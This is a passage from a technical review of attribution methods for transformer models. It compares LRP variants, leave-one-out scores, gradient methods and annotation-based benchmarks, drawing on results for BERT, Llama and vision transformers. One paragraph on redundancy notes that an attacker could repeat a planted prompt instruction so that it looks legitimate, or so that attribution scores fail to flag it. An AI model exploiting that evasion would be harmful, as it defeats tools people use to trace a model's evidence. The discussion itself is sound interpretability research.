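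You and colleagues favour the leave-one-out reference because it ignores a model's internal structure. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) also argue for it, for language models that answer questions from documents. They score a passage by how much the log-probability of the model's original answer falls when the passage is missing, and call this perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance.

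The drawback is that a text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ runs of the model. This is why You and colleagues ask how well relevance propagation approximates leave-one-out scores, since a good approximation would make the extra runs unnecessary.

Leave-one-out scores can now be estimated with less computation, at least for whole passages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reuse the keys and values already computed for the text before the removed passage, which saves about half the arithmetic. They also score paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the most important paragraphs, and they use a small model's scores to approximate those of a larger model from the same family. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.88. Combining these methods can make the computation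 more than 300 times as fast.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of model evaluations needed can depend on the desired accuracy rather than the prompt's length. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly enough as tokens gradually fade out, and each evaluation must also compute higher derivatives. Their experiment used one prompt with 12 passages, for which they concede exact computation may be faster.

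### Removing tokens from the worked head

The attention head in the earlier example had weights of 0.881 and 0.119 on two tokens with values of 1 and 3, so its output was 1.238. If the evaluator freezes the attention weights and removes the first token, the output falls by 0.881 to 0.358. This drop equals the score that CP-LRP gives the token, because a head with fixed weights is a linear function of its values.

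The result is very different if the head recomputes its attention. Liaw and colleagues show that masking a token in the softmax amounts to ordinary attention over the remaining tokens. Here only the second token remains, so it gets a weight of 1 and the output rises to 3. The first token's leave-one-out score is therefore 1.238 − 3 = −1.762.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Removal, frozen attention | Removal, recomputed attention |
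|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.881 | 0.335 | 0.881 | −1.762 |
| Second token | 0.358 | 0.179 | 0.358 | 0.238 |
| Total | 1.238 | 0.514 | 1.238 | −1.523 |

The AttnLRP column sums each token's value and key relevance and leaves out the query's −0.105. Both LRP variants assign the first token the largest positive relevance. With recomputed attention, however, the first token lowers the output because it takes attention weight away from a larger value.

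A little algebra shows where the methods part. Let $w_i$ be a token's attention weight, $v_i$ its value and $O$ the head's output. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i^{\text{frozen}}=w_iv_i,\qquad \mathrm{LOO}_i^{\text{recomputed}}=\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(v_i-O)$$

AttnLRP gives the value half of the frozen effect and passes $\tfrac12 x_i\,w_i(v_i-O)$ back through the softmax, where $x_i$ is the match score. This term includes the right difference, $v_i-O$, but it multiplies $w_i(v_i-O)$ by half the match score, whereas the leave-one-out effect multiplies it by $1/(1-w_i)$. For the first token, these factors are 1 and 8.4. AttnLRP then gives half of this term to the query. The match score is a poor multiplier in any case, as the earlier example with shifted keys showed.

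A two-token text is an extreme case. In a long text, most weights are small, so $1/(1-w_i)$ is close to 1, but the difference between $v_i$ and $v_i-O$ remains. If a token's value equals the head's output, removing the token and recomputing attention leaves that output unchanged, however much attention the token gets. CP-LRP still gives the token a share in proportion to its weight.

### Implementation invariance

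Leave-one-out scores satisfy implementation invariance, since two networks that compute the same function give the same outputs when a token is removed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out this requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and argued that LRP violates it. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they think explanations should not differ for that reason. Gradients meet the requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative however a calculation is divided into steps. LRP's redistribution has no such rule in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP (Shapley values) among the methods that satisfy the requirement, and LRP and DeepLIFT among those that don't.

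The known counterexample for LRP involved networks of rectifying units. You et al. found a simpler one that applies to AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between two factors. If a network computes $2\times3\times4=24$ by multiplying the first two numbers first, the relevance of 24 splits into 12 for the product $2\times3$ and 12 for the 4, and the product's 12 then splits into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If the network multiplies the last two numbers first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

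| | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits, $(2\times3)\times4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splits, $2\times(3\times4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| One operation with three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The discrepancy disappears if the rule treats the whole product as one operation and gives each factor a third. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same answer. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero, the derivative with respect to the first factor is $3\alpha\times4\alpha=12\alpha^2$, so that factor gets

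$$2\int_0^1 12\alpha^2\,d\alpha=8$$

and the calculation for the others is analogous.

An explanation of a particular network can reasonably depend on how that network computes its output when implementations differ in an interesting way. But a user is unlikely to care about the order in which a program multiplies three numbers.

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out are all implementation invariant, but they can give different scores for the same function and input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at the point $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the first input 1 and the second 0, while Shapley values give each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results over the other seems somewhat subjective. They do not compute leave-one-out scores, which would be 1 and 1.

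### Two equivalent networks for handwritten digits

The same regrouping is possible in linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its output is the product $QK^\top V$, which a program can compute as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. If each multiplication splits relevance equally between its two factors, the values $V$ get half of the relevance in the first case and a quarter in the second.

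You and colleagues built both versions as small networks with identical weights. The networks took handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, as sequences of 196 pixels and classified about 85% of them correctly. To compute the leave-one-out scores, You and colleagues set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit.

| Method | Correlation between the two networks' maps | Correlation with leave-one-out scores |
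|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP's maps for the two networks were similar but clearly not the same, so the problem also occurs outside invented examples with three numbers. How much it matters in practice is less clear, because a standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents simply regrouping them. You et al. suspect that standard attention has a related problem but do not demonstrate it.

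Integrated gradients shows that an invariant method can still disagree with leave-one-out scores. Its negative correlation is odd, though, and may be partly due to how the maps were normalised. You et al. normalise each map so that its scores sum to one before computing correlations. If they do this by dividing by the total, every sign is reversed in a map whose total is negative. In the worked head, scores of −1.76 and 0.24 would become 1.16 and −0.16. Reversing a map's signs would also reverse the sign of its correlation with the leave-one-out scores, and this could happen in their experiments on text.

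### Results on BERT

For text, You et al. used versions of the 12-layer BERT-base model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The datasets were SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which consists of full reviews. They removed a token by masking it in every attention layer, so the model recomputed its attention over the remaining tokens. The worked example of an attention head suggests that this should put CP-LRP at a disadvantage, since its scores correspond to removing a token while keeping attention frozen.

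The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out scores and the results of the usual perturbation test, where a larger area between the curves is better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: area between curves | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
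| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with the leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP on SST, even though the model recomputed its attention, and the two did about equally well on IMDB. Apparently the relevance that AttnLRP sends through the attention weights was too inaccurate to help, at least in this model. But CP-LRP's correlations of 0.52 and 0.26 are still far too low for it to replace the measurements. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more correlated with each other, which may explain the smaller difference on IMDB. Removing a single word among hundreds may also change the logit so little that the leave-one-out scores are mostly small fluctuations.

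On IMDB, the area between the perturbation curves was 3.14 for leave-one-out scores, less than half that for either LRP variant. Removing the top-ranked tokens first did less damage with leave-one-out rankings than with LRP rankings, and removing the bottom-ranked tokens first did more. These results are hard to reconcile with treating leave-one-out scores as the true contributions, because those scores should then have the largest area if the area measures how close a map comes to the true contributions.

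These results are compatible because the tests use different inputs. The token with the highest leave-one-out score is, by definition, the one whose removal from the intact text lowers the output most. The other scores also describe the intact text, not the text that remains after that token is removed. If a review praises the acting three times, each piece of praise may have a score near zero until the other two are removed.

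The way You and colleagues drew the curves probably widened the gap on IMDB. To save computation, they removed tokens in blocks of 16, but they computed the leave-one-out scores for single tokens. Each token in a block of praise can have a small score even when the block as a whole matters a great deal. On SST they removed single tokens, and the areas for leave-one-out and the two LRP variants were nearly equal.

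The summed scores of small parts sometimes correlate closely with the effect of removing those parts together. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between the sum of the sentence scores in a paragraph and the effect of removing the paragraph. Their questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on facts in a few specific places. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so sums of single effects are probably less reliable there.

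The IMDB result also reverses the order that Achtibat and colleagues found on film reviews with Llama 2, where AttnLRP beat CP-LRP. BERT lacks the multiplicative feed-forward blocks that accounted for about half of AttnLRP's lead in Llama 2, but their absence does not explain why CP-LRP came out ahead on IMDB.

### Which layers make the difference

To locate the disagreement, You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some of BERT's layers and AttnLRP's in the others. These are some of the resulting correlations with leave-one-out scores:

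| Layers treated as in CP-LRP | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, almost all of the gain comes from the second half of the network. Changing only layers 7 to 12 gives a slightly higher correlation than changing all twelve layers. Among single-layer changes, changing layer 10 helps most, raising the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32.

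You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB figures support this only in part. Changing layer 9 alone raised the correlation to 0.28, but changing layer 11 alone lowered it to 0.21. Changing layers 10 to 12 together also lowered the correlation to 0.21, but improved the maps by the other test, increasing the area between the perturbation curves from 6.36 to 6.72. The differences on IMDB are small, and the tables give no margins of error.

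They give two reasons for the softmax problem. First, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and this even spread carries no information about the input. Second, attention is also nearly even when match scores are large but similar, and AttnLRP's tangent describes only what would happen if those scores changed slightly. Removing a token is a large change, so the tangent can be misleading. They report that several middle and later layers do have flatter attention.

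This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule. Switching a layer from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also stops halving the values' relevance. That halving compounds across layers, and removing it may account for some of the improvement on SST. A variant that changed only one of the two rules would separate their effects.

### Redundant evidence

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent" and 0 otherwise, and a review contains both. Removing either word leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing both changes the output to 0, which shows that the prediction depends entirely on them. Shapley values would give each word a score of one half.

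*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention produces this situation by itself. In its example, a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0. If one of the first two tokens loses its attention, the softmax shifts the weight to the other, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The paper calls this attention self-repair. In the formula for recomputed attention, $v_i-O$ is zero for both tokens.

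CP-LRP gives the first two tokens 0.5 each. AttnLRP gives them 0.25 each, because half the relevance goes to the attention weights and none of that half passes through the softmax to the queries and keys. A correlation with leave-one-out scores would penalize both methods for giving these tokens credit, although most people would consider an equal division sensible.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They looked at the most important attention weights and counted a case when the positions receiving noticeable attention all had nearly the same influence on the output. In these cases, suppressing the two largest match scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. This gap is expected because they selected the cases for redundancy,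 but the number of cases shows that redundancy inside attention is common. The counts don't measure how often whole tokens are redundant, since a token can affect the output through many heads.

They compare the problem to a firing squad, an example from the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier at a time suggests that neither was responsible.

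Their own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications, is meant to estimate joint effects. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax with flatter weights, so that tokens with different values enter the comparison and the gradient no longer vanishes. It also freezes the normalisation scale and halves the gradients of products, much as AttnLRP does. On comprehensiveness, it scored higher than AttnLRP in 17 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, lower in 9 and the same in 4. When Edin and colleagues left out the flatter softmax, the scores usually changed little, but leaving out the halving often reduced them drastically.

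In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of redundancy and argue that a passage should get credit only for information that the rest of the prompt does not contain. Otherwise, they say, a claim that appears five times looks as if it has five independent sources, and an attacker can make a planted instruction look legitimate by repeating it. Their score measures how much information a passage adds about the model's output once the other passages are known, and they prove that exact duplicates each score zero.

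This result does not match Sengupta and colleagues' own illustration, in which two people tell a traveller to turn left. They say that the explanation should credit the first person and give the second almost nothing, but their formula gives both nothing, which leaves the left turn unexplained. The attacker could also exploit the formula in a different way, by planting an instruction twice so that both copies score zero.

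A leave-one-out score of zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to delete one passage from a prompt and keep the rest, but not for someone who wants to know where the model's conclusion came from. Edin and colleagues similarly say of their own method that the choice between single and joint effects depends on the causal question. Since attribution maps are usually meant to show where a conclusion came from, this is a serious weakness of leave-one-out scores as a general reference.

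### Effects that don't add up

Relevance propagation divides up the output, but leave-one-out effects need not sum to it. In the examples so far, they add up to 72 for an output of 24, to 0 for an output of 1, and to −1.52 for an output of 1.24. A correlation ignores a constant scale factor, so a difference in totals alone would not affect it. The mismatch does affect it because it varies from token to token within the same text.

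Edin and colleagues use an example to show why no fixed rule for products can match leave-one-out effects. A query and a key both depend on the same input $X=3$, with $Q=4X=12$ and $K=5X=15$, so their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. Gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the effects through the query and the key separately. AttnLRP halves this, which gives the correct 180.

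But if the query of 12 and the key of 15 come from two different tokens, removing either token lowers the product by 180, while halving gives each only 90. The equal split matches the leave-one-out effect when a token attends to itself but understates it when one token attends to another. Dropping the factor of one half would correct the understatement but overstate the effect when a token attends to itself.

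### Unfamiliar inputs

The concern about inputs unlike the training data, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, also applies to single removals, and You and colleagues acknowledge it for their masking. It matters less here than for perturbation curves, because a sentence missing one word is much closer to normal text than one missing most of its words. Masking a token in attention also leaves the position numbers of the other tokens unchanged, so the input has a small gap instead of a strange replacement.

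Removing "the" may still leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the leave-one-out score for "the" then includes the effect of the bad grammar on the model's output. In a long text, where each word's real effect is tiny, even a small effect from bad grammar could change the ranking.

### Treating attention as one operation

The evidence that CP-LRP tracks leave-one-out effects better than AttnLRP comes from one 12-layer model, two film-review datasets and one way of removing tokens, and the advantage is large on only one of the datasets. You et al. did not test large language models or image transformers. They list most of these limits and add that they did not compare alternative propagation rules exhaustively.

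One version of their paper, though not the one in the workshop proceedings, suggests fixing this by treating larger attention blocks as one operation, just as a single three-factor rule gave 8, 8 and 8 for the product. Researchers already do something similar with image networks, where they merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer before applying LRP so that equivalent networks get more consistent maps. For linear attention, a rule that gave queries, keys and values a third of the relevance each would no longer depend on which product the program computes first.

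You et al. do not give a rule for attention with a softmax, but the worked head illustrates what such a rule might achieve. Suppose the rule used Shapley values for the two tokens, with recomputed attention and an output of 0 when both are missing. Adding the first token changes the output by 1 if it is added before the second token and by −1.762 if it is added after, so its average is −0.381. The second token's average is 1.619. The scores add up to the output of 1.238, as LRP requires, and they have the same signs as the leave-one-out scores: the first token lowers the output and the second raises it.

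Somebody would still have to choose what a head outputs when it has no tokens, and computing exact Shapley values would take too much computation for a head that attends to hundreds of tokens. Equivalent networks could also differ in how they divide the computation between blocks. Treating the whole network as one block would remove this problem, but approximating its Shapley values would take the many model runs that relevance propagation is meant to avoid.

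## Comparing maps with annotated evidence

An evaluator can also test a map without changing the input. Someone first marks the relevant part, such as the subject of a verb, the answer in a passage or the outline of a dog, and the evaluator measures how well the map's highest scores match the mark. This avoids strange inputs with half their words missing, but the evaluator must assume that the model uses the marked part.

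### Measures of overlap

Let $R_i$ be the map's score for token or pixel $i$, and $G$ the marked set. Four measures are common:

- The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring item is in $G$. A looser version accepts any of the top $k$ items. The result is the share of inputs with a hit.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked marked item, averaged over inputs.
- The share of positive relevance inside the marked region is $\sum_{i\in G}\max(R_i,0)\,/\,\sum_i\max(R_i,0)$.
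- Intersection over union first selects a set $P$ of high-scoring items, then computes $|P\cap G|\,/\,|P\cup G|$.

Suppose a language model prefers "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and the word marked as evidence is "key". In this invented example, map A gives "key" +0.6, the first "the" +0.2, "to" and the second "the" +0.1 each, and "cabinets" −0.5. Map B is the same except that it gives "to" +0.7.

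| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, top token | hit | miss |
| Pointing game, top two tokens | hit | hit |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of positive relevance | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Intersection over union, all positive tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intersection over union, one token | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in how the evaluator selects $P$. Achtibat and colleagues compare the positive scores with the mark. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, select as many pixels as the marked object contains.

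None of these numbers would change if "cabinets" had −5 instead of −0.5. The measures therefore do not measure counterevidence, and identifying counterevidence is one reason to use relevance propagation.

### Subject-verb agreement

The marks can come from grammar, because an English verb has to agree with its subject. Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on almost 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinets" above, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would usually be wrong. They used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to locate the subjects. They evaluated maps only for sentences where the model chose the right verb form, which were 92% to 97% of the total, depending on the model.

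They explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus that of the other form. The logit of "is" alone partly reflects everything that makes a verb likely at that point. Most of that evidence also raises the logit of "are", so it cancels in the difference and leaves the evidence about grammatical number.

The comparison included ALTI-Logit, a method from 2023, along with CP-LRP, AttnLRP and two gradient methods. ALTI-Logit splits the final vector into contributions from each block. It traces the attention blocks' contributions back to the input tokens, holding the attention weights constant as CP-LRP does. It does not trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to the tokens, so the token scores account for only part of the logit. Arras and colleagues extended the method to Llama but not to BERT, which would have required substantially redesigning it.

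These are the mean reciprocal ranks. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at each token, without a sign.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
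| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on Llama but comes third on GPT-2, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. The pattern holds for both sizes of each model, so it is probably not due to chance. Arras and colleagues could not explain it, since the architectures share most of their components. One possible explanation is Llama's multiplicative feed-forward blocks, which helped AttnLRP in the removal tests and which GPT-2 lacks. But AttnLRP also beats CP-LRP on BERT, which lacks these blocks too, so they can't be the whole explanation.

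The BERT result also contrasts with the leave-one-out experiments, in which CP-LRP agreed with measured effects on single film-review sentences much better than AttnLRP did. Both experiments used BERT-base, but with different training and tasks. Which variant looks better therefore depends on the reference and the task as well as the model.

Scores from different model families are not comparable because their inputs differ in length. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb hidden, an average of 30 tokens, whereas GPT-2 and Llama receive only the words before the verb, an average of 11. With fewer tokens, random scores are more likely to rank the subject highly. The plain gradient has the highest reciprocal rank on BERT-base but is hardly better than random on Llama.

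The choice of measure matters less here than the choice of model, but it changes the ranking of methods on GPT-2. By share of positive relevance, CP-LRP narrowly beats ALTI-Logit on the small version (0.367 against 0.342) and the XL version (0.407 against 0.402). No method exceeded 0.407 on any model, so even the best maps put most of their positive relevance outside the subject. Some of that relevance may be noise, but some may be correct, since a word like "these" also carries information about number.

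Arras and colleagues also tried per-token accuracy, which worked poorly. It counts a marked token as correct if its score is positive and any other token as correct if its score is zero or negative. Gradient times input had the highest accuracy on all six models, but this ranged from 0.50 to 0.61, and random scores get 0.50. The plain gradient got 0.04 on BERT because its scores are all positive and the marked subject makes up about 4% of the tokens. By the same arithmetic, a map with only negative scores would get 0.96. Arras and colleagues concluded that the sign of the relevance need not change at the edge of the marked region.

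Mistakes in the annotation can matter as much as the choice of method. The paper that introduced ALTI-Logit used a similar benchmark, but it marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even if that subject belonged to another verb. In "The report says that the keys are missing", "report" would have been marked as the evidence for "are". The paper reported a reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81 with newer labels. This difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model. The newer labels will also contain some errors, because parsers make mistakes.

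### Answers in a passage

The 2024 paper that introduced AttnLRP used a different kind of mark, the words of the correct answer in SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages. Achtibat and colleagues computed maps for questions that two now-old language models, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, had answered correctly. They reported how often the top token was in the answer, along with the intersection over union (IoU).

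| Method | Mixtral, top token | Mixtral, IoU | Flan-T5-XL, top token | Flan-T5-XL, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
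| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AttnLRP leads CP-LRP by 46 points on Mixtral but by only 3 on Flan-T5-XL. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's architecture, which uses an extra softmax to route each token to a few specialised feed-forward blocks and also multiplies signals inside those blocks. Flan-T5 has only standard attention layers. But a gap as large as Mixtral's is not typical. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* used maps to find the tokens behind 60 language-model failures, and correcting a failure took 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP.

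AtMan had the best overlap on Mixtral, although it did no better than random in the removal test on film reviews. Achtibat and colleagues note that both AtMan and Grad-CAM do well on questions with a short answer in the text and poorly on less structured tasks.

The annotation marks only the answer, but a model also needs other words to find it. To report how high an expedition climbed in 1922, a model has to connect "1922" in the question with the right sentence as well as find the height. A map that correctly assigned relevance to "1922" would score lower for doing so. Achtibat and colleagues concede that the model does not rely solely on the marked words, and they present these results as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

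### Objects in photographs

For images, the annotation is usually an outline of the object or a box around it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on 8 image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its pointing-game target is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the object. If the object is a baseball bat held diagonally, most of that rectangle is background, and a map can score a hit without highlighting the bat.

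Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which makes the pointing game even easier. On data with large, centred objects, Nishankar and colleagues found that a central blob, the same for every picture, gets a nearly perfect score. Their own method, an extension of LRP to newer kinds of vision transformer, scored 0.97 on one such model, compared with 0.55 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's low score is informative, but the 0.97 is less impressive given how well the blob does.

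They also found that the pointing game can miss a broken calculation. When they applied AttnLRP to vision transformers that its rules don't fully cover, the total relevance collapsed to zero or grew several times too large, but the maps still located the objects well. The pointing game checks only where a map's highest score falls, and that score can fall on the object even when the scores add up to zero.

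Nishankar and colleagues compare the share of relevance inside the object with the share of the image it covers, so that large objects don't inflate the score. If a dog fills 60% of the picture, a uniform map already places 60% of its relevance on the dog, so a map that places 66% there scores only 1.1 times as high. A map that concentrates relevance in the centre of the image would still score well on centred objects.

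Ties also distort the results. Some methods, such as KernelSHAP and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of the image), give every pixel in a region the same score. Quantus, a widely used evaluation toolbox, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, which removed most of these two methods' advantage. It also averaged every map over squares of 16 by 16 pixels to compare fine and coarse maps fairly. This raised the score of LRP with the gamma rule from 0.873 to 0.968 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where it and AttnLRP then scored highest.

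*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, also from 2026, reports much weaker results for LRP on the same kind of model. The variant it calls Pe-LRP has pointing-game scores of 0.614 on ViT-Base and 0.633 on DeiT-Base, while ViT-CX, which takes about 70 times as much computation, scores 0.700 on both. The paper's own method beats Pe-LRP by 41% and 31%. The two papers use different LRP rules and images, so a pointing-game score for "LRP" is hard to interpret without those details.

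### Whether the model uses the marked evidence

Kim and colleagues object to the whole approach, using the example of a model that recognises baseball bats. People expect the model to rely on the bat, but it might have learned that a hitter and a glove usually mean a bat is present. A faithful map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, and the pointing game would count it as a failure. The test is therefore least reliable when a model relies on such associations, and detecting them is one of the main reasons for making attribution maps.

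The same ambiguity affects human annotations of text. Sarpong and Commey point to ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the evidence for several language tasks. Methods that do well on removal tests often fail to find the words that people marked. We cannot determine from the annotations whether the maps are wrong or the models use different evidence.

For subject-verb agreement, changing the subject can test the assumption. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", which differ only in the number of the subject. It adds up the model's probabilities for about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs. If the higher total switches from singular to plural, the subject must have caused the switch, because nothing else changed. The sentences come from templates, but many natural sentences could be edited in the same way.

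*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) instead tests attention inside a tiny transformer, with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on artificial agreement sentences. In three of four training runs, blocking the verb position's attention to the subject in a single layer reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%. In the fourth run, some of the information travelled through the other layer. These models clearly used the subject, but the sentences contained no other clue to the verb's number.

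Natural English sentences often contain clues to the verb's number besides the subject. In "These keys to the cabinet are", the word "these" shows that the subject is plural, and BERT can also use the words after the verb. The subject is still a good guess at what the model uses in the sentences of Arras and colleagues, especially given the misleading nouns. But a perfect map would not necessarily score 1.

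### Planted shortcuts

A more reliable way to know what a model uses is to put the evidence there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers. They took ordinary training texts, inserted special tokens that occurred nowhere else and set the label according to a rule. These altered examples enlarged the training set by 20%. They used three rules:

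- One token determines the label. A review with the first special token is negative and a review with the second is positive.
- The token determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

Two checks establish that the model relies on the shortcut. The model trained on the mixed data should almost always be right on new texts with inserted tokens, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on them. In the experiments, the first model was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second 50%. The evaluator then computes precision, the share of inserted tokens among the one or two tokens ranked highest in the map.

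Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The table shows the range of precision across three datasets and three rules, using the best baseline for integrated gradients.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
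| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The plain gradient, the simplest method, was by far the most reliable on BERT. It also had the best reciprocal rank on BERT-base in the agreement test, while gradient times input did poorly in both tests, so the two kinds of annotation give consistent results here. But the plain gradient was near random on Llama, so the recommendation to use it may not carry over to newer models. Its scores are also unsigned, so it can find the planted token without showing which label the token supports.

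A method that worked on one shortcut could do poorly on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found a single planted token, but its precision on long film reviews was only 0.35 when the shortcut depended on two tokens together. On BERT, averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

The original words are still in the review, so "superb" might affect the logit even when the planted token decides the label. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by planting tokens that contradicted the original label, which gave very similar results. It is fair to test whether the planted tokens rank highest, but less fair to require that they receive all the relevance.

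They did not include LRP in their comparison. Running CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the same texts would be a natural next step, particularly for the rule that requires two tokens. If one token affects the label mainly by changing how the model attends to the other, AttnLRP should have an advantage.

### Synthetic images

Kim and colleagues built the equivalent for images, a benchmark called SMERF. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, usually on a black background. The label follows a chosen rule. In a simple task, the large box alone determines the label. In a harder one, the large box determines it when the small box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

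To confirm that the trained network follows a rule, they generated pictures with every combination of objects the rule covers and checked that the network was almost always right on each. Their main measure is the share of the map's attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and they count more than half as a success.

For simple rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT generally passed. But when the picture also contained an irrelevant object, some of the attribution moved to it, although the rule had not changed. For complex rules, these three methods barely reached one half on average, and the others mostly scored lower. Apart from one version of LRP on one task, no method passed on every combination of objects in any complex task. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly everything in the picture whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the maps. Photographic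 backgrounds made the results worse.

Labels that depend on a missing object are a problem for this benchmark. Suppose the label is 1 only if both boxes are present, and a picture contains just one. The label is 0 because the other box is missing, but a map can't score an object that isn't there. Kim and colleagues mark no object as relevant in such pictures.

The tested networks were all convolutional, but the design doesn't require this. A version for vision transformers would show whether AttnLRP works better on rules that combine several objects.

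### Grids of images

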